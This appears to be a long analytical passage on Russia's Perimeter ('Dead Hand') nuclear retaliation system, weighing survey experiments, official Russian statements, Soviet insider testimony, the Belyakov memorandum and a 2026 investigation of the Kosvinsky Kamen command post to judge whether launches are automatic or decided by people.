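In Schwartz and Horowitz's Estonia experiments, everyone who read the automated threat also read that intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on. This is the experiments' most important limit for interpreting Russian claims, because a real allusion to the Dead Hand, like the one former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev made in 2025, comes with no such confirmation. The experiments measure how people react to an automated system they have been given every reason to believe in, not whether they believe a government that says it has one.

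Schwartz and Horowitz deliberately compared strong forms of the two threats. They wrote that doubt about whether the system was on could certainly weaken the automated threat.

A rough calculation shows how much doubt about the automatic system might weaken the reaction. The imaginary analyst who heard a public boast put the chance that the system existed at 23%. If that analyst otherwise reacted like the British public in the first study, and the reaction was proportional to that chance, the 12.3-point increase in the perceived chance of nuclear use would fall to about 2.8 points. The real figure could be even lower, since someone who suspects Putin of lying about the computer may also doubt the rest of his threat.

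It could also be higher. If the MPs gave way because they felt unsure, and not because they thought nuclear war was more likely, doubt about the system might make them more cautious. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) lean toward this view in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, writing that their results suggest a "reasonable non-zero probability" of automation might be enough to make states think harder about backing down. That is plausible, but they never varied the probability, so the experiments don't show whether 10% would be enough or 80% would be needed.

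In the same article, Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that it would be hard to make a claim of automation credible. A government is very unlikely to show a rival the source code, because the rival might find a weakness in it. They expect a claim to be more believable from a government that is losing a war, or from an autocrat who doesn't trust his own military. They also note that spies or intercepted communications might help show whether the claim is true.

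If automated threats work because intelligence agencies confirm them, a bluffing government would have to fool foreign agencies as well as the public, and a government that really had such a system might want evidence of it to leak. A simple experiment could test whether confirmation matters by giving one group the announcement with confirmation, a second group the announcement alone, and a third the announcement with a statement that the agencies had found no sign of the system. The difference between the first two groups' reactions would show how much of the effect depends on confirmation.

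### Real threats and stated risks

Surveys about the war in Ukraine are more realistic in one respect, because respondents have actually heard the threats. Wucherpfennig and colleagues ran a large survey in Germany about the Russian nuclear threats meant to deter arms deliveries to Ukraine. Large shares of the public found the threats credible, and those who did were much less willing to send modern weapons. So threats can have an effect without any confirmed order behind them. But experimental manipulation did remarkably little to change people's views of the threats. This makes it harder to separate cause and effect, since people who already opposed sending weapons may have been more inclined to believe the threats. It also suggests that another announcement, about automation or anything else, might not change many minds.

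*Examining public support for Ukraine's defense against autocratic aggression* (Rudolph, Haggerty and Thurner, 2026) gives some support to the idea that a small probability can be enough. The researchers asked 10,011 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Italy to choose between pairs of strategies for supporting Ukraine. The strategies varied randomly in features such as cost, casualties, lost territory and the risk of a Russian nuclear strike, which was 0%, 5% or 10%. Compared with no risk, a 10% risk made people 9 percentage points less likely to choose a strategy. Russian influence over Ukraine's government, compared with full Ukrainian sovereignty, made them 11 points less likely to choose it. People evidently care a lot about a 10% chance of nuclear use, but here too the researchers stated the risk as a fact, so respondents didn't have to infer it from what a Russian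 official had said.

Most real Russian threats are closer to the vague warning in the Estonia scenario than to either explicit threat. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, found that most of the so-called nuclear threats Russian leaders made between February 2022 and the end of 2024 were frightening allusions or symbolic gestures, with no change in the status of nuclear forces. It makes an exception for late September and early October 2022, when public and secret evidence indicated that Russian military leaders were preparing for possible nuclear use. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Chronological tracing of nuclear signalling between Russia and NATO during Ukraine war* (2025) also classes most Russian signals as attempts to make the risk of escalation feel uncontrollable, rather than as explicit threats. In the British experiments, a precise, confirmed threat had the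 largest effects, but Russia has seldom if ever made one.

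## Russian statements and weapon displays since the 1990s

The Soviet Union built something close to a doomsday machine, Perimeter, and kept it secret, which is odd if such a machine is useful only when the enemy knows about it. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, dates the start of Perimeter's service to 1985. George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Ronald Reagan's presidency, told Thompson that he had never heard of it. Yuli Kvitsinsky, the lead Soviet arms negotiator at the time, said that nobody had told him about it either. The United States, by contrast, made sure the Soviets knew about its nearest equivalent, a command aircraft kept in the air around the clock from 1961 to 1990 that could order a launch if the ground centers were destroyed.

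### Explanations for the Soviet silence

Some of the silence was probably habit, since the Soviet military was secretive about nearly everything. Thompson also mentions a fear that the Americans would work out how to disable the system, the motive that Green and Long's theory of clandestine capabilities predicts. But he thinks the main reason was that the system's builders weren't trying to influence Americans.

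Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had helped build Perimeter, and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, said that the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. Zheleznyakov said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". After the United States put accurate Pershing II missiles in West Germany in December 1983, Soviet planners assumed that they would have 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first explosion. A leader who thinks he must launch within that time or lose the chance to retaliate may well launch on a false alarm. With Perimeter, he could switch the system on and wait to see whether the warning was real, because retaliation would follow an attack even if it killed him.

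On this account, only Soviet leaders needed to know about the system. This fits Podvig's reconstruction, in which the whole procedure lets leaders put off the irreversible step. But the account comes from two veterans speaking about a quarter of a century later, one of them about his own work, and it flatters the system. It also explains only why publicity was unnecessary, not why the system was kept secret. A system that calmed Soviet leaders could have deterred American ones as well, and Yarynich thought so. "It's nonsense not to talk about Perimeter," he told Thompson, because publicity might deter a future enemy. So habit or the fear of countermeasures must still explain some of the secrecy.

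Soviet officials may also have been saving the announcement for a crisis, one of the ideas Podvig reports. Their silence in peacetime therefore doesn't show whether they ever meant to announce anything.

The reticence continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. In February 2009, Thompson tried to raise the subject in Moscow with Vladimir Dvorkin, a former official of the Strategic Rocket Forces, and was shown out almost immediately. That October, ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action* (2009) reported his impression that top officials in both countries were still reluctant to discuss it.

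### Blair's disclosure in 1993

Bruce Blair, an American scholar at the Brookings Institution in Washington and a former launch officer for Minuteman missiles, made Perimeter famous. He had spent years interviewing officers in charge of Russian nuclear weapons, and he published what some of them had told him in the *New York Times* on October 8, 1993.

Blair's *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) centers on an exercise on November 13, 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. According to Blair, the General Staff began the exercise by sending a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that unlock nuclear missiles and enabled the station to act on its own. The station then sent a launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of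 Kazakhstan and relayed the order to a heavy missile there, which left its silo and flew to the Kamchatka peninsula.

Blair wrote that the system allowed thousands of warheads "to be launched automatically" if the top commanders were dead. Further down, though, he wrote that a small team at the radio station had to "carry out certain mechanical procedures", and described everything else as "totally automated". This leaves open the main question, which is whether the team could refuse. Yarynich, who had been writing about Perimeter with Blair since 1993, told Thompson that the people in the bunker "can" launch, and asked to underline the word.

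American sensors could confirm that a second missile flew after the first, but not what the people at the radio station did in between. Blair's account of that part came from his interviews, and American officials corroborated key details.

The Roanoke Times (1993), in a story taken from the *New York Times*, reported that some American intelligence officials doubted Blair. They thought the system unlikely but possible and said that the available evidence didn't support it. Stephen Meyer, an expert on the Russian military who had advised the CIA, found the report "quite credible". He said that many of the pieces had been known for some time and that Blair had connected them. Robert Gates, who had recently been CIA director, said his instinct was that "they wouldn't do that", but added that the Soviets had done other things people said they wouldn't do. Sixteen years later another former director,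 James Woolsey, told Thompson that he hoped to God the Soviets had been more sensible. Both men were judging by what a sensible government would build, which is a reasonable starting point but doesn't show what the Soviets built.

Blair was not a Russian spokesman, so there is less reason to suspect that his article was meant to deter an attack. But he wanted both countries to take their missiles off alert, and the risk that a machine might start a war by mistake was a good argument for that. He was fairly even-handed, writing that American commanders had long held advance authority to retaliate in much the same circumstances.

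### Russian confirmations in 2011 and 2018

Official confirmation came in 2011, eighteen years after Blair's article. According to Ryabikhin, General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told the national newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimeter existed and was still on combat duty. By Ryabikhin's account, Karakayev confirmed nothing more, and in 2019 Ryabikhin still described the system's characteristics and capabilities as unknown.

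Karakayev also made claims that outsiders could check. In December 2011 he told the press that his forces planned eleven missile launches for 2012. *Rocket Forces launch plans* (2011) reported that they had carried out only three of the ten launches planned for 2011. Karakayev had raised the total by including a launch from December 2010, on the ground that it belonged to the "2011 academic year". This inflated the count only slightly, and missile programs fall behind schedule everywhere, but it suggests some caution about those of his announcements that outsiders cannot check.

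*No plans to reduce the number* (2016) supports his claim that Perimeter's command missiles exist. It places them with the missile division at Yur'ya, the only one of Russia's twelve missile divisions that has no combat missiles.

The next burst of publicity came in the autumn of 2018, when the United States was preparing to leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which had kept American and Soviet medium-range missiles out of Europe since the late 1980s. Viktor Yesin, a retired colonel-general who had led the main staff of the missile forces from 1994 to 1996, told the Russian weekly *Zvezda* that Perimeter "is functioning, and it is even improved". Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized* (2018) translates the news agency report of the interview.

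The interviewer then asked whether the system could guarantee retaliation if the enemy struck first. Yesin answered that by the time it was working, Russia could launch only the few weapons that had survived. He was arguing that if American missiles returned to Europe, Russia should plan to strike first rather than retaliate, and his argument depended on Perimeter being inadequate. He may have been giving an honest professional opinion, trying to frighten Europeans out of hosting the missiles, or both. As *Russian Defense Policy* points out, he didn't explain how anyone engages the system or mention the sensors that supposedly let it work alone.

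Two weeks later the state news agency TASS asked Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, about experts who called the Dead Hand ineffective. He replied that the system was effective and highly secure, and that even people in the highest offices did not discuss its "names, codes and usage algorithms" (TASS, *Diplomat describes Russia's nuclear arms control system as effective and secure*, 2018). TASS then added a background paragraph, which said the system's key feature is that it can respond to an attack "automatically". That description is the agency's own and not an official statement from Ryabkov, who had declined to discuss the subject.

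Far more detailed claims have come from unofficial sources, including articles by the retired general Khalin and a 2026 investigation of the command bunker.

### Medvedev's post and Trump's submarines

The best-known Russian reference to the Dead Hand is a joke that Dmitry Medvedev, the former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, made during a dispute with Donald Trump. In late July 2025 Trump shortened his deadline for Russia to end its war in Ukraine from 50 days to 10. Medvedev replied on X on July 28 that each new ultimatum was "a threat and a step toward war", according to RFE/RL's *Trump Orders Nuclear Submarines Near Russia After Medvedev's Doomsday Threats*. Trump told him to watch his words and mocked the "dead economies" of Russia and India.

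Medvedev answered on July 31 in a post he published only on Telegram, according to Meduza's *A step towards war* (2025). In Meduza's translation, he advised Trump to remember his favorite films about "the walking dead" and "how dangerous the fabled 'Dead Hand' can be", and finished with a laughing emoji. TASS's *Medvedev reminds Trump about dangers of 'walking dead'* (2025) gives a different English version, which refers to the danger of a dead hand, "even one that doesn't exist in nature".

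In one translation Medvedev alludes to a legendary weapon, and in the other he jokingly denies that there is one. Most readers probably took the remark as a playful hint. In neither version does he mention sensors, computers or who decides to launch. News outlets added the claims about automation. RFE/RL said the system was designed to launch missiles automatically, while StratNews Global called it "semi-automated".

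On August 1 Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines "to be positioned in the appropriate regions" in case Medvedev's statements were "more than just that", according to his post quoted in Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"*. He didn't say whether the submarines carried nuclear weapons or only ran on nuclear power, and the Navy declined to comment. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had already said that he didn't regard Medvedev as a decision-maker, but that Medvedev's words would still have an impact.

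The Kremlin did not respond until August 4, when its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that "everyone should be extremely cautious with nuclear rhetoric" (Meduza, *Kremlin spokesman says everyone should be extremely cautious with nuclear rhetoric*, 2025). He said he saw no escalation, because American submarines are always on combat duty. He added that Russia held "a responsible position" and that Putin's stance was well known (TASS, *Russia maintains responsible stance on nuclear rhetoric*). He neither repeated nor withdrew what Medvedev had written.

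Analysts disagree about how much Trump's order meant. Heather Williams, in CSIS's *What Trump's Submarine Threat and Russia's INF Exit Really Mean*, calls the exchange cheap talk, aimed mostly at audiences at home. Missile submarines are valuable because nobody can find them, so outsiders could not tell whether these two had moved. Lavikainen (2025), in *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, takes the order more seriously. He thinks Trump's advisers helped write the message, partly because it gave Medvedev's title correctly, and that the order probably improved the submarines' readiness somewhat. He also considers it a useful warning that Russian threats might bring an American response.

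Williams has the stronger argument about what anyone could observe, since Lavikainen infers the change in readiness from the wording of a post. But Lavikainen may still be right that the post had some effect, because a Russian planner can't rule out that the submarines moved. *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* (Perkovich, 2026) describes France signaling by moving submarines instead of making a statement. In March 2022 Emmanuel Macron sent two additional missile submarines to sea without announcing it, so that three of France's four were out at once, and let the Russians notice.

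### Poseidon and Burevestnik

Russia has advertised two other weapons in much the same way as the Dead Hand, and outsiders have been better able to check them. Poseidon is a large nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean and destroy a coast, and Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile with supposedly almost unlimited range.

Poseidon, a torpedo then named Status-6, became public in November 2015, when Russian television covered a meeting between Vladimir Putin and his military chiefs. Footage shot over an officer's shoulder showed a page about the torpedo, which was meant to contaminate an enemy's coast so badly that nobody could use it for a long time. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that the cameras had caught some secret material and that it wouldn't happen again. Many foreigners suspected a deliberate leak. The suspicion is reasonable, because Russian state television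 doesn't usually broadcast secret documents by mistake, and Peskov could have called the page a fake.

The leak, whether deliberate or not, described a real program. The Pentagon listed such a torpedo in its February 2018 Nuclear Posture Review. On March 1, 2018, Putin used animated films to present it to the Russian parliament, together with Burevestnik and several other weapons. He called them an answer to the 2002 American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and said that since nobody had listened to Russia before, they should listen now.

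Some of the best evidence about Burevestnik is evidence the Russian government would have preferred not to provide. In August 2019, an explosion at a naval test site on the White Sea killed at least five nuclear specialists and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. American officials later said the explosion happened while a crew was recovering a Burevestnik from the sea. The accident is stronger evidence that the program was real than any animated film.

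In October 2025 Russia's chief of the General Staff told Putin that a Burevestnik missile had flown 14,000 kilometers in about 15 hours. Norwegian intelligence confirmed a launch from the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, but the general's statement is the only public evidence for the distance and the engine's performance. A few days later Putin announced that a Poseidon torpedo had run on its own reactor. A torpedo test is much harder for foreigners to check than a missile flight. Williams writes that Poseidon "reportedly" went into production in 2023, and the qualifier seems right because no foreign inspector has visited the factory.

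Russia has shown at least one weapon from the 2018 speech to American inspectors. According to *Russian strategic nuclear forces*, Russia showed them Avangard, a glider that carries a warhead at very high speed, in November 2019 "to maintain viability" of New START, the treaty that then limited the two countries' long-range weapons. It would therefore be wrong to dismiss the whole speech as theater, even if the military value of these weapons is doubtful. In PONARS Eurasia's *Russia's hypersonic weapons don't fundamentally change much*, Podvig argues that the hypersonic ones make little difference to the strategic balance.

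None of this provides much evidence about Perimeter. Even a successful test of Poseidon can't show whether a person or a machine would decide to release the weapon, though it would have to steer itself once under way.

### Why Russian officials advertise

Fear of decapitation is the explanation closest to Perimeter's original purpose. In his February 2019 address to parliament, Putin warned that American missiles in Europe might reach Moscow in 10 to 12 minutes, almost the same figure that had worried Soviet planners in 1983. According to Meduza's *Following Putin comments, pro-Kremlin pundits gleefully (and incorrectly) imagine a missile strike* (2019), he said Russia would target both the launchers and the places where people had decided to deploy them. Yesin was worried about the same missiles when he brought up Perimeter. The fear seems genuine, since Russians have expressed it in private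 and in public for forty years. But it would give Russia reason both to want a working system of automatic retaliation and to want others to think it has one.

Russia officially justifies its new weapons as a response to missile defense, but Russian officers have undermined that justification. Karakayev told the Defense Ministry's newspaper that the American sites in Romania and Poland had an effectiveness of "almost zero" against his forces, as Interfax's *Russia upgrades its strategic systems* reported. Dvorkin (2019), the retired officer who met with Thompson, writes that Moscow exaggerates the danger from missile defense. The official reply is that Russia is preparing for future defenses, which is possible, since military planners do think decades ahead. But that can't explain much of the talk about the Dead Hand, because an interceptor that can stop a warhead will stop it whether a person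 or an automated system ordered the launch.

Since 2022 an obvious purpose of Russia's nuclear signaling has been to limit Western help for Ukraine. Medvedev's quarrel with Trump began over a deadline for ending the war. Lavikainen thinks Russia mainly wants to detach the United States from the war. That would explain why the Kremlin responded so mildly once Trump reacted, since a public nuclear quarrel with him would have made this harder. Perkovich would count the mild response as part of the same effort, because governments can gain support by relieving fear of nuclear war as well as by raising it.

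Russian nuclear statements also have a domestic audience. Putin gave the 2018 speech less than three weeks before a presidential election. Medvedev wrote his post in Russian, on a platform popular with Russians, about an American president whose own social network Russia bans. Television hosts go further than officials do. Vladimir Solovyov told his viewers that two Poseidons could finish off the United States (Khomenko, *Russian State TV Host Says Its Nuke Could Wipe Out Trump's America*). It is very unlikely that he had American planners in mind. Russia publicizes its command systems as well as its weapons. NATO StratCom COE, a research center that works with NATO, found that Russian publicity for the large Vostok exercise in 2018 stressed improved command and control.

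Some observers think the boasts hide weakness. Ryabikhin says Russia relied on its nuclear weapons after the Soviet collapse, when its conventional forces were in decline, several early-warning radars had ended up in other countries, and most of its warning satellites were near the end of their lives. A country that may not see an attack coming has good reason to want a system that still works after the attack has landed. The American physicist Theodore Postol goes further in Standard's *The US anti-missile system would not intercept a single Russian nuclear warhead*, saying that Russia lacks a capable space-based warning system and probably has automated retaliation.

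Postol's conclusion does not follow securely. Russia's need for such a system gives it a reason to build one, but also a reason to pretend it has one, and Podvig's procedure of waiting for explosions would work despite bad satellites while leaving people in charge. If officials advertised Perimeter to hide weakness, they should have started in the 1990s, when Russia was weakest, but official confirmation came in 2011, after money had begun to return. The explanation better fits the years after 2022, when the Russian army was struggling in Ukraine, although by then Russian statements were mostly about using nuclear weapons and hardly ever about Perimeter.

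Russian officials give a simpler account, saying that they only respond to what others do. Yesin, in Interfax's *U.S. trying to renounce nuclear parity with Russia*, accuses the United States of seeking undivided military superiority and says that Russia and China are bound to take countermeasures. Putin said in October 2022 that Russia had never raised the possible use of nuclear weapons on its own initiative and had only hinted at it in response to Western leaders. His claim is hard to reconcile with his warning at the start of the invasion, when he promised unprecedented consequences for anyone who interfered. But a response to U.S. actions is a reasonable explanation for why Yesin brought up Perimeter in 2018, just as the INF Treaty was collapsing.

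### Counting threats

Several organizations have tried to count Russia's nuclear signals. The American broadcaster Voice of America counted 135 Russian "nuclear threats" between February 24, 2022 and December 17, 2024. Researchers at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs have compiled a chronology of Russian nuclear signaling and the responses to it. The latest edition, written with colleagues in Prague, is 553 pages long.

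Perkovich's paper for Carnegie disputes the figure of 135. He sorts words into allusions, which remind people that a state has nuclear weapons, and expressed threats, which come with a demand. He sorts actions into gestures, which the other side is supposed to notice, and real preparations. To judge how serious a statement is, he asks whether it came from the leader who can order a launch, whether it contained a clear demand, whether the country's losses meet its own criteria for nuclear use, and whether the country would have to act at once. For an action, he asks among other things whether the government tried to hide it.

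Medvedev's post fails every question about statements, but Putin's speech of September 21, 2022 does much better. Ukrainian forces were routing his army in the Kharkiv and Kherson regions, and he said that Russia would use all available weapons to defend its territory, adding "This is not a bluff". American intelligence, which had also intercepted Russian military communications, told President Biden that the chance of nuclear use was as high as 50% if the Russian lines collapsed and Russia's hold on Crimea was in doubt. Perkovich counts this as the only supposed threat that materially changed the risk of nuclear war. In nearly all the other cases, American, British, French or NATO officials said they had seen no preparations.

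The comparison with force movements makes this work persuasive, but it has a weakness. The public has never seen the intelligence from autumn 2022, and Perkovich says he has heard only vague allusions to what it contained. He also acknowledges that the absence of visible preparations does not prove a threat was empty, because a government that meant to use a nuclear weapon would try to hide them. Still, one serious threat in almost three years is far fewer than 135.

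Counts like these measure whether Russian leaders seemed ready to use nuclear weapons, not how much of the launch process is automated. The weapons at issue in 2022 were short-range weapons for use on or near the battlefield. People would have had to take the warheads out of storage, mount them and drive them to a launch point on orders from above, whereas Perimeter is meant for a situation in which no one is left to give such orders.

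## Testing the claims about Perimeter against documents and insiders

Outsiders can check claims about Perimeter better than most claims about nuclear command, because some Soviet papers are now public and several people who worked on the system have talked about it. Blair's 1993 article left open whether anyone still has to decide to retaliate once the leadership is dead. There is now fairly good evidence that someone did have to decide in the 1980s. The evidence about the 2020s is newer and more dramatic, but most of it bears on other questions.

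### The Belyakov memorandum

In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party Central Committee's department for military industry, wrote an internal paper on making Soviet strategic forces more effective. Podvig translated part of it on his website in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). Belyakov complained that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal "to create a fully automated retaliatory strike system". The top leadership would activate the system in a crisis "(with a notification to the adversary)".

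Perimeter had gone into service that January. If it could already retaliate without a human decision, Belyakov would have had no reason to complain. Even he proposed using the automatic mode only in emergencies, not keeping it ready in peacetime.

The memorandum is much better evidence than a speech, because Belyakov was trying to get a weapons program moving. The officials who controlled such programs could find out what the armed forces already had, and he would have looked foolish asking for a system that already existed. He did have a reason to exaggerate how badly they had neglected the idea. His department dealt with the defense industry, and *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that this industry used its influence to deliver more weapons than the armed services wanted. But that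 motive would not lead him to hide a working system.

Soviet officials had kept Perimeter from their own chief arms negotiator, so perhaps someone also kept an automatic mode from Belyakov. That seems unlikely, since the industry he dealt with would have had to build it. The bigger limitation is that a paper from 1985 can't show what the Soviet Union or Russia did afterward.

### Soviet insiders who contradict each other

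In the early 1990s John Hines, who worked for a Pentagon contractor, interviewed retired Soviet generals and weapons designers. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) reproduces the records, and two of the interviews contradict each other about the Dead Hand.

General Varfolomei Korobushin had been deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces and responsible for their control systems. He told Hines in December 1992 that a system was in place "right now" that would automatically launch every remaining missile, even if all the leaders and command centers were gone. He said a combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger the command rockets, so there was "no need for anyone to push a button". When Hines asked whether an earthquake might set it off, Korobushin said "the system is not on" and was only for a crisis.

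Even a system reserved for crises could have been on for years. Vitaly Kataev, a senior adviser in the Central Committee's defense industry department, said in the same conversation that he and his colleagues had regarded the early 1980s as a crisis, "a pre-wartime period", and had kept someone on duty every night.

Nine months later Viktor Surikov, who had spent more than thirty years building and testing missiles, gave Hines a different story. He said that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger, with seismic, light and radiation sensors, and that the director of his institute and a senior party official had approved it. According to Surikov, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, the general who had told Hines about an automatic system. Hines and colleagues recorded that the trigger "was never realized".

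General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine, largely agreed with Surikov. He said the Soviets had explored automatic systems but found them too dangerous and unreliable, and had halted the work. But Burr and Savranskaya note that several interviewees described the automatic trigger as deployed, and that Blair and Steven Zaloga, another writer on Soviet nuclear forces, agreed.

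Surikov's account deserves more weight than Korobushin's, because a designer who wants to impress an American visitor doesn't usually volunteer that his own side rejected his work. Korobushin was answering a question about an American directive that suggested early strikes on the Soviet leadership, and he brought up the Dead Hand to show that the directive "would have been futile". Although the Soviet Union no longer existed, he was boasting about its deterrent to someone who worked for the Pentagon.

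Surikov's story also fits the Belyakov memorandum. Hines placed Akhromeev's rejection after September 1984, when Akhromeev became chief of the General Staff, so Belyakov may have been complaining about that rejection in 1985.

Still, both interview records are based on notes, and the witnesses disagreed about the basic plan for nuclear war, a much larger matter than a trigger. Korobushin said that Soviet forces had prepared to launch while an American attack was still on its way. Surikov said that the basic plan was to strike first, because knowledgeable people didn't believe the command system would survive an attack. Podvig thinks the main plan was to ride out the attack. Senior officials could evidently spend decades inside the system and still disagree about how it was supposed to work, so one insider's confident description isn't enough to establish how it did.

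Soviet planners also considered a version of Perimeter with a timer. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) takes this from Podvig's book on Russian nuclear forces. Once someone had activated the system, the command rockets would launch automatically unless an order to stop arrived within a set period. The planners abandoned the idea because of the risk that nobody could stop the launch. The design was cruder than Surikov's, which also required signs of a nuclear explosion. With only a timer, a broken communication link might have started a war by blocking the order to stop.

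### Yarynich and the people in the bunker

Yarynich, the colonel who helped build Perimeter, is the main witness on what the crew of a reserve command post would do. In *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, the exiled businessman and Kremlin critic Mikhail Khodorkovsky (2026) writes that in the original arrangement, the decision passed to this crew once nuclear explosions had occurred and contact with Moscow was lost, and that the command missiles would fly only if the crew gave the order.

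According to Khodorkovsky, Yarynich was the source for Blair's disclosure. Blair wrote in 1993 that warheads could launch automatically, and Yarynich later clarified that people made the final decision. The two accounts therefore rest largely on the same information and shouldn't be counted as independent evidence for and against an automatic Perimeter. Yarynich's clarification should carry more weight than Blair's original phrase because Yarynich knew the equipment.

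In 2009, Yarynich told Thompson, "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military" (reprinted in History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*). Given everything else he said about Perimeter, he probably meant that no leader would have to make the whole decision alone within a few minutes. Out of context, the quote can be misread as praise for a machine that takes responsibility away from people.

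Yarynich's testimony and the Belyakov memorandum support each other well. Yarynich spoke to Western researchers long afterward, and he liked the system and wanted others to see it as sensible. Belyakov wrote in secret at the time and thought the system wasn't automatic enough. Two people with such different motives are unlikely to have made the same mistake. But neither shows how much freedom the officers had to refuse, and both were describing Soviet arrangements.

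### What the journalists found at Object 1335

Danwatch, the *Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group that Khodorkovsky founded, published the most detailed evidence about the present system in September 2026. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), the Danish part of their joint investigation, is about Object 1335, the command post inside the mountain Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals.

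Over many months in 2024, Danwatch collected more than two million Russian military procurement documents from a public database. Russian authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access, but the journalists got around this with scripts and servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The Insider puts the whole collection, including other public records, at about 2.5 million documents.

Large purchases for the mountain began in 2018. The Insider reports about 20,000 metric tons of steel, while The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia upgrades secret Ural bunker tied to 'Dead Hand' nuclear command system* (2026) gives at least 22,000. Buyers also ordered at least 56,500 tons of cement, about 600 kilometers of electrical cable, and filters to keep out radioactive dust. Satellite images show heaps of excavated rock and what look like six new entrances. The records list at least 24 underground spaces,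 and a former soldier said people could get around the tunnels by bus.

This is strong evidence that Russia has built a lot there. Officials who order cement for a real project need to get the amounts right, and a fake would have required thousands of consistent orders as well as real piles of rock. The Kremlin didn't answer the journalists' questions, which would be unusual for a government that had spent so much to send a message.

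The records can't show who or what gives the launch order. One describes permanent facilities for personnel on combat duty, the Russian term for active watch. So people work in the mountain, but they could be there to make the decision or to look after the machines. The Dossier Center also found an order for cooling equipment with a capacity of about 5 megawatts. That suggests a lot of transmitters and computers, which a command post would need whether people or machines made the decision. An automatic trigger could be a small piece of equipment that would never appear in an order for steel.

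If anything, the construction is slight evidence that a human decides whether to retaliate, because a government willing to leave that to a machine would have less need to keep a crew alive through a nuclear attack. The evidence is only slight because the machine and the people maintaining it would also need protection.

### Whether the system was ever off

Danwatch says military analysts had believed for decades that the site was dormant. According to The New Voice of Ukraine, Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear expert at Stanford, told the journalists that the simplest explanation for the building work was that Russia was "probably putting the Dead Hand back into operation". Podvig replied that Russia cannot reactivate the Dead Hand because it was never deactivated.

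Podvig's argument is stronger. In 2011, seven years before the large purchases began, General Karakayev said that Perimeter was on combat duty. At least one prominent analyst, Blair, did not think the mountain at Kosvinsky was dormant. He wrote in 2003 that it "restores Russia's confidence in its ability to carry out a retaliatory strike", a line that a reader quoted to Podvig in the comments on his 2006 post.

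Podvig relies mainly on a poster, found by the Dossier Center, about the history of the military unit at the site. According to the poster, Soviet planners first proposed a command post of "absolute" protection between 1975 and 1980, had chosen this mountain by 1981, and began construction in 1982, and work "continues to the present day". Podvig says this chronology leaves no doubt that the post has been operating for some time. That may be a little too strong, since a unit's poster about its own history is unlikely to say much about years when little worked. But the post is only one of several, along with command aircraft, and the wider command system could have kept operating without it.

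According to The Insider, retired Russian Major General Khalin wrote in 2022 that work was under way at the post to put Perimeter's automation system on experimental combat duty. Colonel Y. Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the post had gone on combat duty in 2023, after years of trial operation. Andreyev probably meant the modernized installation, in which case his account doesn't contradict Podvig. Engineers often test a new system while an older one, or another command post, stays on duty.

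### General Khalin's two modes

The most important claim about automation comes from Khalin, who helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. He wrote in *Veteran Missileman*, a Russian military newspaper, that the country's leaders now had virtually reliable means of retaliating in both "automated" and "automatic" mode. The Insider quoted him in 2026 as saying that the facility has the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

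He probably chose these words with care. The distinction is standard among Russian engineers, and he would have had no reason to name both modes in the same sentence if he thought they were the same. He may have meant only that silo missiles can fire without their crews, but that has been true since the 1980s, so it would be odd to present it as the result of a recent upgrade.

Khalin could have been sending a signal for the Russian government, showing a veteran's pride in his work, or simply disclosing a fact. A signal is less likely given that he was writing in Russian for former missile officers, and foreigners noticed only because journalists went looking. No senior official seems to have repeated what he wrote, whereas Putin presented Poseidon to parliament with animated films. But contractors needed a license from the security service to work on the site, so a retired general who writes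 about it openly may well have permission. A government that wanted foreigners to believe in an automatic system might also prefer that they discover the evidence themselves.

Pride explains the article more easily. Khalin led part of the work, and engineers like to describe everything their product can do, so his phrase "virtually reliable" should be discounted. But pride usually leads people to exaggerate how well something works. Inventing an entire operating mode would be bolder, especially in front of readers who had spent their careers in the same forces, though few of them would have seen the new equipment. No outsider can test the claim.

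His article is therefore reasonable evidence that the upgraded post has an automatic mode. It is stronger evidence than anything Medvedev has posted, but weaker than a crew manual would be. Khalin's articles count as one source because he wrote all of them.

Khalin described a capability, but he did not say that anyone had switched the automatic mode on, that the General Staff planned to do so in a crisis, or that the leadership had approved rules for it. An earlier Dossier Center report, which Meduza's *This was Russia today* (2025) summarized, described Perimeter as a system that someone activates before hostilities. That agrees with Belyakov's proposal and with Korobushin's remark that the system was not on. Even people who describe the most automatic versions of the Dead Hand generally say that somebody must turn it on first.

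### The case for alarm

Khodorkovsky accepts that the leadership would have to put the system into automatic mode, but he still finds Khalin's claim alarming. He sees an officer who has to take the final step as the last safeguard against a mistaken nuclear strike, because the officer can hesitate, question the information and check it again.

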